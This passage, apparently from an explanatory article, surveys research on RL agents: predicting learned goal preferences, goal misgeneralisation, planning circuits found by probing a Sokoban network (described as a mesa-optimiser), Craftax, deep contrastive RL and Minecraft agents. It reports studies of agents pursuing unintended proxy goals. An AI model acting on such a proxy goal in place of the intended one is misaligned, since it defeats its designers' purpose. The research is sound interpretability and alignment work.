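Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, imitates training with ten adjustable numbers instead of the agent's 4.8 million parameters. These numbers, the latent variables w, determine how much the agent values each colour and shape. An object's value is

v = φ · Sw

where φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's colour and shape. The table S sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects others. For objects A and B, the predicted chance of reaching A first is

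P(A) = e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither. To simulate a stage of training, the method adjusts w in the direction that makes the agent more likely to reach its training goal. If there is only one object in the maze, it ends up close to

w(new) = w + Sᵀφ × (1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

Here v is the goal's value before the stage and 1/τ is the value at which learning stops. The fraction therefore measures how much is left to learn. A second stage starts from the numbers the first stage produced.

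The formula accounts for two of the patterns. First, once S is fitted to the data, training on red crosses lowers the values of blue and of diamonds each by less than 5% of what the red cross gains, so an earlier preference for them can survive. Second, if an agent already values red, a red cross starts with a higher value, so there is less left to learn and the cross shape gains less.

The researchers fitted S, τ and the starting value of w to the 57 numbers in their data. With the fitted values, an agent trained only on red crosses and offered a blue cross and a red diamond should reach the cross first about 56% of the time, the diamond first about 12%, and neither about 32%.

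#### How well the predictions work

For this part of the study, Brown and Young added agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, bringing the total to 298 agents. They measured the gap between predicted and observed choices with a loss that is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0.368 |
| Based on the last training stage only | 0.204 |
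| Based on all stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The method correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 87.7% of clear cases. When the researchers recalculated the agents' choices without the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, accuracy was 79.0%. The method also worked for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it had a loss of 0.185 on agents with two stages, compared with 0.378 for predicting equal chances.

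An agent's earlier goals clearly help predict its later choices, but knowing their order adds almost nothing on average. Order did matter when two goals shared a feature, and Brown and Young think their model may not fully capture this effect. They also trained each agent with only one random seed, a significant limitation because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change what an agent prefers. All the agents used PPO and the same type of network in the same kind of maze, so the fitted numbers may not apply to other algorithms, networks or mazes.

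### Is "goal" too strong a word?

Shah and colleagues define goals through behaviour, so even a network that only turns an image into a move can have one. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it amounts to doing that task well there. The network doesn't need an internal representation of the goal or any desire to achieve it. For goal misgeneralisation, they also require that the network could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, because otherwise the failure might just be a lack of skill.

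Langosco and colleagues used a more formal test to estimate whether an agent's path through a grid was directed at some goal or came from fixed reactions to the square in front of it. They wrote the test paths themselves to imitate the different failures. The test gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with 6.7% for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. In larger games, it quickly becomes impractical to list and compare all the goals an agent might have.

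*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a score for how well a policy fits the hypothesis that it is pursuing a given goal. By this measure, a mouse that avoids cheese as effectively as possible can be as goal-directed with respect to cheese as one that seeks it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective, because the result depends on how the researcher describes the agent and its possible goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese or any food. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training fitted "get the coin", "go to the wall" and "move right" equally well, and researchers needed two changes to the game to narrow these down to "move right".

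The behavioural definition is still useful, because "it goes to the corner" predicts what an agent will do in mazes it has never seen. But it doesn't cover how the agent chooses its path. An agent that plans its whole route in advance and one that chooses each move from the current image can take the same path, and by this definition they have the same goal. Mini and colleagues found a marker for the cheese inside their network, but they did not establish whether the network uses it to plan a route.

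## Sokoban: looking inside an agent for a plan

Testing whether a network plans its route before moving is easier in the puzzle game Sokoban than in the cheese mazes, because a Sokoban player that doesn't look ahead soon makes a mistake it can't undo. In one family of Sokoban agents, researchers can read many of an agent's coming moves from its memory. When they edit that memory, the agent often acts differently.

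### How one push can ruin a level

Sokoban (Japanese for "warehouse keeper") dates from the early 1980s. The player walks around a small warehouse and must push every box onto a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and a box in a narrow passage can block the player from everything behind it. When levels can be any size, the game is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately (polynomially) with the puzzle's size.

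A small level shows the danger. P is the player, A and B are boxes, each x is a target and # is wall.

```
########
#..#####
#PAx.Bx#
#..#####
#..#####
########
```

Pushing A right onto the nearer target first would block the corridor. The player could then approach B only by pushing A ahead of it, and it can't push two boxes in a row. Pushing A up first would trap it in a corner. The only solution starts by pushing A down one square. The player then walks along the corridor, pushes B onto the far target, comes back, and pushes A up and then right onto the nearer target. This takes at least 17 moves.

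The usual reward encourages this mistake. An agent earns 1 point for each box it gets onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses 0.01 per move. Pushing A right earns a point on the first move. If the agent then wanders until the limit of 120 moves, its total before discounting is −0.2, compared with 11.83 for the 17-move solution. The first reward is easy to find here, unlike in Montezuma's Revenge, where it was almost impossible to find, but taking it may be a mistake.

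### An agent with no planning procedure

Programs that play such games often plan explicitly. They try out moves in a model of the game and compare the results, using a model that the programmers supply or the agent learns. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) tested whether an agent would learn to plan when given neither a model nor a procedure for comparing moves. The agent started from scratch and learned from reward alone.

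Their network is called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, and its memory has the same layout as the board. In the standard version, three layers each store 32 channels, so every square has its own set of numbers in each layer. A layer updates a square's numbers mainly from that square, its immediate neighbours and the current image. The network runs through all three layers three times before it chooses a move. Each pass is called a "tick", so one move involves nine layer updates, and the memory carries over to the next move. A layer uses the same weights at every square, so whatever it learns to do in one part of the board it can do in any other.

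The agent trained on 900,000 generated levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 board, counting the outer walls. After a billion steps, it solved 99% of held-out levels from the same generator. A large network without memory solved 96%, and an agent with a learned model of the game solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues also made harder sets of levels by keeping only those that a trained agent had failed ten times. Their best agents solved 95% of the medium levels and 80% of the hard ones. The agent tested on the hard set had nine different layers and a single tick, so repeating the same layers isn't the only way to get good results. A conventional search program guided by a small DRC network solved 94% of the hard levels but took 10 hours, while the agent took less than 48 minutes.

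The researchers judged planning by behaviour. An agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from relatively few examples, and do better with more time to think. DRC did well on all three. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller version. After training with four boxes, it could also handle seven, with a loss of 3.5 points. And when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start, giving the network more time to compute on the same image, it solved about 5% more of the medium levels.

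Behaviour like this suggests planning, but a network might also produce it from a very large stock of learned reactions, such as "never push a box into a corner" or "clear a doorway first". Some of those reactions might take a few ticks to settle. To tell planning from learned reactions, researchers had to look at what the network stores.

### Reading future pushes with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple test of whether certain information is present in a network's internal numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights for each possible answer:

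score(k) = w_k · g

Here g is the list of numbers from the network and w_k is the list of weights for answer k. The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights on cases where they know the right answer, without changing the network, and then test the probe on new cases.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC agent and fitted two kinds of probe to its memory. For each square, one probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the other predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Both can predict "never". The correct answers are known only after an episode ends, so the team recorded 3,000 episodes to fit the probes and 1,000 to test them.

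A probe might work out the solution by itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the network. These probes could hardly have done so with 160 weights and the numbers from a single square. Probes that received the image of the level instead of the network's memory did far worse.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues fitted similar probes to another DRC agent and tested them on hard levels. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

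### How the plan forms and changes

Bush and colleagues drew the box probe's predictions as arrows on the board after each tick. Short chains of arrows appeared next to boxes and targets. Chains from boxes grew forwards and chains from targets grew backwards until they met. Several chains could grow during the same tick.

Some early chains were wrong. For instance, the arrows might lead two boxes to the same target, then a few ticks later lead one of them to a different target. The researchers also built levels in which a wall appeared across the planned route after the first move, and the arrows shifted to a route around it. The network adapted less reliably when a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, switching to the shorter route in three of the five examples in the paper.

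They tested revision most directly on levels with the same trap as the small level above: a target at the entrance to a corridor, a box next to it, and another box and target at the far end. If the network revised its plan for the small level as it did for theirs, the planned paths would change like this:

| Plan | Path of box A | Path of box B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | right, onto the near target | right, onto the far target | A blocks the corridor, so B never moves |
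| After revision | down, then later up and right, onto the near target | right, onto the far target | both boxes reach targets |

The first plan for A forms quickly because A is next to a target. Meanwhile, the agent's own planned path grows backwards from B along the corridor. When this path reaches the entrance, it has to cross the square where the first plan would leave A. The plan for A then changes, unless the agent has already pushed A.

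Longer corridors should therefore require more thinking time, and they did. With corridors of length 2, the agent solved at least half the levels without any extra steps. To do the same, it needed one extra step for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14.

This also explains why extra thinking time helps most before the first move. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the medium levels that their agent could solve only when given six extra steps to think. Without those steps, the agent had put its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

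The agent had even learned to give itself extra time. It had no action for waiting, but it sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began within the first five steps, and making the agent pause for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early ones. When the researchers replaced a circle with a pause of the same length, the agent made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. Some circles were probably accidents, but most seem to have given the network time to improve its plan.

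### What happened when researchers changed the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check for this, Bush and colleagues wrote their own plans into the agent's memory. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent to walk to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and at one square they also added the weights for the direction that starts the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level the long way. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6%. Edits of similar size based on random weights succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. Box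 edits succeeded less often in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random edits.

The researchers wrote in only the beginning of the long route, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest. That would be hard to explain if each arrow only triggered the next move. But the researchers also repeated the "never" edits at every step, which kept pushing the agent away from the short route.

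Edits on ordinary hard levels had less effect. Taufeeque and colleagues succeeded in changing the direction of a single push in 49.3% of cases. Many failures came from directions that would have got the box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any safe one worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. After they stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and followed it.

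The probe for the agent's own steps shows why such tests are necessary. It predicted those steps fairly well, scoring 72 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed and false predictions (the box probe scored 86), but edits based on it changed the agent's behaviour in only 7.1% of cases.

### The machinery that builds the plan

The next study made probes largely unnecessary. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of a DRC network and found that 59 of them store paths. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. The network builds the paths in four ways:

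1. **Starting.** The image of a box, a target or the agent produces high values on the squares around it.
2. **Extending.** The weights copy a high value to the next square in the same direction. They also copy it into a turn, but more weakly, so a path tends to go straight until something stops it.
3. **Pruning.** Walls produce negative values. These stop a path from growing and can spread back along it, erasing the dead end so that another route can form.
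4. **Choosing.** If a square has high values for several directions, they suppress one another until only the strongest is left.

In the small level above, the player has to push A down from its starting square and later push it right from the same square. The network handles such cases with separate channels for pushes up to about 10 steps ahead and pushes roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. Once the agent has made the first push, the later one moves into the short-term channels.

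The researchers tested this account by changing the values in the agent's channels. When they erased what the path channels had stored from one step to the next, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. In one level, they turned the negative values at a wall positive, and the planned path went through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change protected a path from pruning in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

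Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and similar weights for extending paths. Most of them also showed the same pattern of suppression between directions.

### A plan or a stock of reactions?

Whether the agent plans depends partly on the definition of planning. For Bush and colleagues, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. The probes and path channels are strong evidence that the network forms plans, and the edits are strong evidence that the plans guide its moves.

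The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is the weakest part of the case. The network drops routes that run into walls and changes plans that would block a corridor, but Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found no sign that it stored a value for each plan. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and picking the best, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

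In later work, Taufeeque and colleagues found that paths compete within the network, but did not find that it compares their outcomes. In one test, they started the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. It usually picks short routes because they are completed sooner, and the first complete path suppresses the others.

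They still describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. That label fits only if keeping the first route that connects counts as optimising.

These results are poorly explained by saying that the agent has only learned to react to each board with a move. That would not explain why the agent needs more time when a corridor is longer, or why a false value at a wall sends a planned path through that wall. Each step in building a path is still a simple reaction, such as copying a value to the next square unless there is a wall. But the result is a plan because the agent applies these reactions many times to a map of future moves before it commits to a push.

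A plan doesn't require memory either. Taufeeque and colleagues could also read future pushes from a network without memory. This network builds a new plan at every move as the image passes through its layers. It can't use extra thinking steps, and it solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC after the same training.

### Larger levels and other games

The planning works best on levels about the size of those used in training. DRC's output stage accepts only 10-by-10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a small readout that works on boards of any size. On puzzles from public collections, the agent solved 221 of 486 levels that fitted the original size, but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. It solved 87% of a set made for children and none of the 50 levels in a collection called "Sokoban". The replacement agreed with the original output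 on only 77.9% of moves on medium levels, so it may have caused some of the failures.

A simpler test used zig-zag corridors, which require a long path but almost no choices. The agent solved them up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, even with more time to think. The later study traced this to path values that fade with distance. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 kept the values strong enough to solve zig-zags of up to 25 by 25, but larger changes could leave the network stuck in a loop. The network had learned a method of extending paths that works far beyond its training levels, but its original weights were only strong enough for short paths.

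The agent also makes odd mistakes on small boards. In one level, it kept trying to put two boxes on the same target. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the whole plan.

Almost all of this evidence comes from DRC networks playing Sokoban, a combination that makes plans unusually easy to find. The player can see the whole board, nothing happens by chance, and each square has its own place in the network's memory. There are also obvious places to start building a path, either forward from a box or backward from a target. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man, but leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

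## Craftax and humanoid mazes: what more experience and deeper networks add

The Sokoban agents could see the whole board and planned up to about 50 steps ahead. In Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, an agent sees only its surroundings and an episode can last 100,000 steps. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, reports an agent that learned from scratch over 20 billion steps and earned 71% of the game's maximum return. It was trained with PPO, the method behind the hide-and-seek agents. A second project trained simulated humanoids with far less experience but with networks up to 1,024 layers deep, and they learned to get over maze walls.

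### The game and its 67 achievements

Craftax has nine floors. The agent starts on the surface, where it gathers materials and makes tools and armour. It then goes down through a dungeon to a fire realm, an ice realm and finally a graveyard, where it must defeat a boss. Throughout, it must fight off monsters and find enough food and water. According to *The Craftax Benchmark*, the developers' page about the game, a developer who knew the rules very well needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run for the first time.

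Craftax rewards an agent the first time it completes each of 67 achievements in an episode, with larger rewards for harder ones. The maximum return is 226, and Cornelisse's agent earned 162. It crafted armour, learned to cast fireballs and fought its way down to the fire realm, two floors above the boss.

Cornelisse gives two reasons why the game is hard. First, the agent has to balance progress against survival. Gathering material for armour exposes it to monsters now but makes the dungeon safer later. Gallego (2026), in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, gives a numerical example. Suppose one way of doing a subtask works 90% of the time but leaves the agent so weak that it then finishes the game only 20% of the time, so its overall chance of finishing is 18%. If another way works 80% of the time but leaves the agent well supplied, with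 a 50% chance of finishing, the overall chance is 40%.

The second difficulty is credit assignment over very long stretches. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 5,000 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its value. The achievements shorten some of the gaps between an action and its reward, since the agent earns a reward for making armour as well as for what it later does while wearing it. But only the first drink of water in an episode earns a reward, so the agent has to learn the value of later drinks from the other rewards it collects by staying alive.

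### Which achievements are within reach

Cornelisse let a network with random weights play 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each to find out how much of the game an agent discovers by accident. The network often woke up, placed a plant and made a wooden pickaxe. The estimated probability per episode was 0.01 for placing a stone and 0.004 for entering the dungeon. The network never completed 53 of the 67 achievements.

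An achievement that never appears in 1,000 episodes could be either very rare or practically impossible. If random play had a one in 100,000 chance of reaching it in each episode, Cornelisse's test would probably miss it, but 20 billion steps, equivalent to 2 million episodes of 10,000 steps, would produce it about 20 times.

Once an agent has learned some easier achievements, it is also more likely to stumble on certain new ones. Cornelisse uses the term reachability for the question of which ones. Suppose an agent acting at random inside the dungeon completes a certain achievement 1% of the time. If it enters the dungeon in only 0.4% of episodes, it will get that achievement in about one episode in 25,000. Once it has learned to enter the dungeon every time, the chance rises to one in 100, although it hasn't learned anything about the achievement itself. Tools make new achievements reachable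 in the same way, since an agent that has made a pickaxe from wood can mine stone, which it can use to make a better pickaxe and mine iron.

Craftax's achievements give it a built-in curriculum, unlike Montezuma's Revenge, where researchers added novelty bonuses. Random play completes each of 14 achievements at least occasionally, so PPO has rewards to learn from at the start. Progress can still stall when the agent reaches the next achievement too rarely to learn from it.

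### How far more experience goes

With 1 billion steps of experience, plain PPO earns less than 20% of the maximum return in Craftax. Cornelisse's agent trained for 20 times as many steps and earned more than three times as much. It also had 14 million parameters and an LSTM, a recurrent network that can help an agent keep track of ladders and resources that are out of view. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the extra experience, because the agents may have differed in other settings too.

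More training steps don't always improve PPO. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues found that PPO can stall because its estimates from sampled experience become poor approximations of its objective. A baseline agent from earlier work stopped improving at 5 billion steps. PPO kept improving long past that point when the team ran more copies of the environment in parallel and adjusted the other settings to match.

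Even in Craftax-Classic, an easier version of the game, achievements at the end of long chains remain difficult. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a PPO agent that trained there for 100 billion steps, though its gains began to shrink at around 10 billion. The fully trained agent completed almost every achievement in each episode but still struggled to eat a plant and collect a diamond, which are each the last step in their chain. A copy saved at 10 billion steps collected a diamond in 35% of 10,000 episodes. In the full game, *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) tested several algorithms that train an agent to pursue whichever goal it is given, and many of the goals were never achieved.

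Programs written by language models have got further than Cornelisse's agent, but they don't start from scratch. Gallego had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 write and revise a policy as ordinary code, and the models could read the game's source code. The program reached the last floor in 50% of 2,048 new worlds, and a later version beat the boss in 28%.

This kind of search was also limited by how far the program could get. While the models judged their changes by whole episodes, the program reached the last floor in only 0.29% of worlds. The program improved when the models got feedback on each floor and could restart from saved states, as Go-Explore does. In a control experiment, a model had the most advanced form of feedback from the start but no working program to improve. None of its programs reached the last floor, so it could not use that feedback to tell better changes from worse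 ones.

### Learning to reach goals without a reward

Craftax rewards an agent at many points during the game. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, instead trained agents without rewards or demonstrations. The agents controlled a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid in a physics simulator. Each received a goal, such as a place to reach, and a list of numbers describing its situation. Some tasks took place in a maze.

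The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, can learn from any attempt because every attempt leads somewhere. A humanoid that falls over two steps into a maze has missed its goal, but it has recorded one way to reach the spot where it fell. From many such recordings, a critic learns which actions tend to lead to which later states.

The critic consists of two networks. One turns a state s and an action a into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s, a), and the other turns a goal g into a list of the same length, ψ(g). The closer the two lists are, the higher the score:

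f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖

(The paper prints this without the minus sign, but training would then push matching pairs apart.) For each recorded state and action, the training program picks a state g⁺ that the agent reached later in the same run and mixes it with states from other runs. The critic then has to pick out the right one. Its loss is

loss = −log( e^f(s, a, g⁺) / Σ e^f(s, a, g) )

where the sum covers g⁺ and all the wrong candidates. The fraction is the probability the critic gives to the right answer. With three candidates at equal distances, that probability is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. If training moves the right candidate to a distance of 1 and the others to a distance of 3, the probability rises to 79% and the loss falls to 0.24.

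The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest score for its current goal, which are the actions most closely associated with reaching that goal in the agent's experience. The score therefore serves the same purpose as the Q-values in the corridor, and Wang and colleagues show that it represents the value function of a reward for reaching the goal. "Without reward" means that nobody has to supply that reward during training, although people still choose the goals.

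An agent can therefore start learning before it reaches any assigned goal, which a reward-based method cannot do when the reward is sparse. The agent still has to reach distant parts of the maze to learn which actions lead there.

### From 4 layers to 1,024

Networks for tasks like these usually have two to five layers. Very deep ones are hard to train, so Wang and colleagues used residual connections, a standard technique in image and language models. Each block of four layers adds a correction F(h) to its input h instead of replacing it:

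h(next) = h + F(h)

A block that has nothing useful to add can pass its input on almost unchanged. The networks also did worse without a step that keeps the numbers in each layer within a steady range.

The team measured how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. These are seven of the ten tasks:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
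| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
| Humanoid, U-maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 |

The paper's abstract gives the gains as 2-fold to 50-fold. The largest ratios come from tasks where the shallow network almost never succeeded. In the humanoid's big maze, a 1,051-fold gain was 59 more steps near the goal, while a 2.5-fold gain on the pushing task was 454 more.

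Making the layers wider also helped, but in the three tasks where the team compared width with depth, going from 4 layers to 8 helped more than going from 256 units per layer to as many as 2,048. Adding depth also takes fewer parameters. A network with 32 layers of 256 units has about 2 million, while one with 4 layers of 2,048 has roughly 35 million.

Deeper networks changed the humanoid's behaviour as well as its scores. It fell over or threw itself towards the target with 4 layers, but walked there upright with 16. In the U-maze, where a wall stands between the start and the goal, the 64-layer agent struggled to get around it and often collapsed. The 256-layer agent went over the wall, either by folding forward and levering itself across or by sitting on top and wriggling to the other side. Only closeness to the goal counted, so training did not favour walking around the wall over climbing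 it. Scores in this maze kept rising as the critic was deepened to 1,024 layers. The policy network stayed at 512 because training became unstable when it was deeper.

### What the deeper networks learned

In one of the ant's mazes, the ant has to first walk away from the goal to get around a wall. Wang and colleagues mapped the critic's scores across this maze. The 4-layer critic gave high scores to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even if the wall was in between. The 64-layer critic's scores followed the path the ant has to walk, so a policy that acted on them would lead the ant around the wall.

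A deeper network might do better because it learns more from the same experience or because it explores more and so gets better experience. To separate these effects, the team trained three networks at once. One collected all the experience, and the other two, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that. With a deep collector, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments, but with a shallow collector, both learners did poorly. Depth therefore helped in both ways, and a deep network couldn't make up for experience that left out most of the maze.

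The team also tested pairs of starts and goals that the agent hadn't trained on. In a U-shaped ant maze, they trained only on pairs at most 3 units apart, then tested goals up to about 6 units away. The 4-layer network reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units from the start. The 16-layer network did moderately well, and the 64-layer network sometimes reached the farthest goal, which required combining short trips into a longer route. This transfer is narrower than in XLand or the cheese experiments, because the maze was the same in training and testing.

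### The cost, and where depth did not help

Training in the humanoid U-maze took 3.2 hours with 4 layers, 17 hours with 64, and 134 hours with the 1,024-layer critic. The deeper networks took longer because they required more computation. The runs used 100 million to 400 million steps of experience, at most a fiftieth as many as Cornelisse's agent had.

Deeper networks brought little or no improvement to the standard reward-based methods that the team tested, including soft actor-critic (SAC), which is common in robot control. Their scores stopped rising at 4 layers, and some fell beyond that. Contrastive learning also mostly failed to benefit from depth when the agent learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of collecting its own. In two of three such tests, performance dropped sharply between 4 and 64 layers.

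The 64-layer agent beat all the other methods on eight of ten tasks, and on seven of them it passed SAC's final score in less training time than SAC had needed. The two exceptions were the humanoid mazes, where SAC learned faster at first and the 64-layer agent only caught up with it. The 50-fold and 1,051-fold gains were in these two mazes. Those ratios show how badly contrastive learning did there with 4 layers, but they don't show that shallow networks in general can't learn these mazes.

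### Are the new behaviours sudden?

Wang and colleagues report that scores often jump at a critical depth instead of rising smoothly. That depth varied between tasks, from 8 layers in the ant's big maze to 64 in the humanoid U-maze. Each depth was a separate network trained from scratch, so the jumps are differences between finished agents and don't show that any one agent suddenly acquired a skill during training.

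The measurements could make the change look more abrupt than it was. The researchers doubled the depth at each step, so a jump between 32 and 64 layers could hide a gradual rise across the 31 depths in between. The score also counts only time spent near the goal, so a humanoid that gets most of the way and then falls scores zero, the same as one that falls at the start. Balance and steering could therefore improve steadily over several depths before the score changed.

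The difference in behaviour is harder to dismiss, because walking is a different way of moving from throwing oneself at a target, and a humanoid either gets over the wall or doesn't. But a small improvement in ability may be enough to cause this change, because an agent that gets slightly further also collects experience from places it couldn't reach before. The experiment with separate collectors and learners fits this explanation, since high scores required both good experience and a deep network. Something similar happens in Craftax, where an agent that learns to enter the dungeon reliably can practise there in every episode instead of once in 250.

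## Minecraft and NetHack: long games played from scratch and with prior knowledge

Minecraft resembles Craftax in that a player needs each tool to get the material for the next, and every game can take place in a new world. Researchers have trained agents to find a diamond in Minecraft using videos of people playing, the agent's own experience, or recorded games alone. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that four copies of a language model had gone much further and finished the game. They already knew a great deal about Minecraft, so it is harder to tell what they learned by playing. The same difficulty arises with NetHack, an old and notoriously hard dungeon game that a language model finished in September 2026.

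### The tools that lead to a diamond

A Minecraft player starts with bare hands in a world made of blocks. The usual way to a diamond is to:

1. break tree trunks by hand for logs, and turn the logs into planks and sticks;
2. build a crafting table from four planks;
3. make a wooden pickaxe from three planks and two sticks, which can mine stone;
4. make a stone pickaxe from three pieces of stone and two sticks, which can mine iron ore;
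5. build a furnace from eight pieces of stone and smelt the ore into iron;
6. make an iron pickaxe from three iron ingots and two sticks;
7. dig deep underground, find diamond ore and mine it with the iron pickaxe.

A Minecraft player who breaks diamond ore with a stone pickaxe destroys the ore and gets nothing. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that people who know the game take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. Random play has trouble getting even the first log, because breaking one by hand means holding down the mouse button for about three seconds, or 60 actions in a row, and letting go early loses the progress.

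### VPT: imitating people on video

OpenAI's Video PreTraining, or VPT (2022), got around this by imitating people. YouTube has a huge amount of Minecraft video, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. OpenAI paid people to play while software logged their actions, then trained a network on these recordings to work out the actions from the video. That network labelled 270,000 hours of YouTube video. A second network, the policy, learned to use what was on the screen to predict the player's next action.

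VPT didn't get very far along the chain through imitation alone. Hafner and colleagues report results over 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each for a version trained further on videos of the early game. It made sticks in 53% of episodes and seldom got anything beyond them. Some of the stone it collected came from accidents, such as an exploding monster. OpenAI then trained VPT with reinforcement learning in the game, and it went on to craft diamond tools. Imitation had given it a policy that sometimes reached a reward, so reinforcement learning had rewards to learn from.

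### DreamerV3: practising in a learned world model

A world model can stand in for the real game because it predicts the result of each action. For the corridor with the lever, it could be a table that gives the next cell and the reward for every cell, lever position and action. After one successful run, the agent could use the table to replay that run six times and fill in all seven values without taking another step in the corridor.

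The Minecraft screen is too complicated for a table, so the agent DreamerV3 uses neural networks. It repeats this cycle:

1. Play the game for a while and store the images, actions and rewards.
2. Train the world model on the stored experience. The model compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code and the reward from the current code and the action.
3. Start from a stored moment. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the result, the policy chooses again, and so on for a number of steps.
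4. Calculate the return of this imagined sequence, using a critic to estimate what would come after the last step.
5. Make the actions that did better than expected more likely, then go back to the real game with the new policy.

For n imagined steps, the simplest form of the return is

R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

where v is the critic's value for the final state. Suppose γ is 0.997, and 100 imagined steps bring no reward but end beside some iron ore, in a state worth 0.8. The return is 0.997¹⁰⁰ × 0.8, or about 0.59. If the critic had valued the starting state at 0.5, the advantage is 0.09, so training favours the actions that led to the ore. The agent can therefore learn from short imagined sequences even when the diamond is thousands of steps away, provided that the critic's values are roughly right.

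DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a specially designed curriculum. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; revised version in *Nature*, 2025) reports that every DreamerV3 agent trained on the game found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. Several other strong algorithms got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. The researchers had not tuned DreamerV3's settings for Minecraft.

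The researchers also shut off DreamerV3's learning signals one at a time and found that it depended mainly on learning to reconstruct what it saw, and less on predicting rewards and values. This helps explain why it copes with a long chain of steps, since the world model can learn from every image, even when there is no reward.

The agent had some help. The researchers made blocks break much faster than normal, and the agent could craft an item with a single action instead of moving a pointer through the crafting menu. In each episode, it also earned a reward the first time it obtained each of 12 items leading up to and including the diamond. Like Craftax's achievements, these rewards divided the long search into shorter ones.

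### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings alone

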